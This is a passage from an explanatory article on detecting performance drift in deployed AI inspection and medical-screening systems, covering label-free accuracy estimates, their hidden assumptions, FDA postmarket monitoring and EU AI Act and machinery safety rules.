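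This alarm would catch a failed lamp that doubles the number of flags, but not the loss of a rare defect. If the line produces two hairline cracks a day and the system stops finding them, the average falls from 100 flags to 98, which is well within normal variation. Breast screening has the same difficulty. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week differences and warn that these make drift hard to detect when disease is rare.

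Slow changes can also go undetected if the software compares each week's images only with those from the week before. A lamp that dims by 1% a week loses about 40% of its brightness in a year, although no single week's change looks unusual. Comparing each week's images with those from the qualification trial avoids this.

An alarm shows only that something has changed, and the change may be harmless. For example, metal from a new supplier could be shinier without being any harder to inspect. Someone has to check labelled cases to find out whether accuracy has suffered.

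### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled images. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

The simplest method averages the confidence scores. If the average is 0.96 and the scores are well calibrated, 96% of predictions should be right. This assumes that the scores stay calibrated on new images. They did not in Ferdous's test with darkened food photographs, where accuracy collapsed but internal confidence hardly changed.

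Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on new images without requiring its confidence scores to be true probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled images. Developers find the score that 950 of those images exceed, then count how many new images exceed it. If 900 of 1,000 new images do, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This works only if a given score is as good evidence of a correct prediction on the new images as it was on the labelled ones. If the model labels a new kind of defect "no anomaly" with high scores, the estimate will be too high.

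Disagreement between two models can also be used to estimate their error rate, provided that their errors are independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of welds, including 4% that both get wrong. With only two classes, they disagree on 2% of welds. Assuming independence would then give an estimated error rate of about 1% for each model, a fifth of the true rate. Shared errors on this scale are realistic, since all five Stanford monitors missed 22% of the bleeds that the commercial product had missed.

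If only the prevalence has changed, the share of flagged cases is enough to estimate it:

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The screening system in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If it starts flagging 9.25% of people, the formula gives a prevalence of 5%, ten times the original figure. But a new scanner that raised the false alarm rate to 8.8% would produce the same share of flags with no change in prevalence. In the London test, the human readers helped separate these explanations, because a real surge in cancer should have raised their recall rate too.

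No method can avoid such assumptions altogether. In an earlier example, 1,000 radiographs showed the same faint line, and 30 of the welds were cracked. Suppose a bad batch of welding wire raises that number to 60. The images look the same and get the same scores, so every label-free estimate is unchanged even though the number of undetected errors doubles. These estimates are better for deciding when to run an audit than for replacing one.

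### What US rules require

Regulators have traditionally focused on evidence gathered before a device goes on sale, and much of that evidence is limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the FDA-cleared devices to registered prospective trials and found that three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

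In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. For AI devices, the FDA has gone further in a non-binding draft guidance. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes it as advising that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that tests on stored data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked companies and hospitals how they detect drift and what triggers a closer check, but it proposed no new requirements. Device manufacturers' groups replied that existing controls are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026)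 also requested comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

A manufacturer that finds drift may need to change its product. A predetermined change control plan lets it make certain changes without a new application, if the FDA has authorised the plan in advance. One such change could be a new threshold for a new scanner. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the plan must include performance requirements for the changes.

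National monitoring of AI devices is only beginning. On 3 December 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how they perform in use. ECRI had previously pointed out that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools are wrong or how often their errors reach patients. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results, but it will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027. In the meantime, ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, recommends that buyers decide how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026).

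### What European rules and safety standards require

European medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Organisations that use these systems must monitor their operation and report serious incidents.

A 2026 amendment postponed most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

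Many factory inspection systems will probably fall outside these rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation excludes systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". Software that checks the print on a shaver is a clear example.

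The amendment also moved machinery to a separate part of the Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that part, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The main technical requirements for AI with a safety function in machines will instead go into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 apply to protective systems, for example a camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close. They distinguish dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics detect from those that stay hidden until someone tests the whole function. For a simple system with one channel, the average chance that a hidden failure is present when the system has to act is about

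λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. If a camera fails unnoticed once every 20 years on average, yearly tests keep this chance at about 2.5% and weekly tests reduce it to about 0.05%.

The formula assumes that the equipment worked at first and later broke. A network that has never recognised hairline cracks has had the fault since installation, and weekly tests won't reveal it unless they include hairline cracks.
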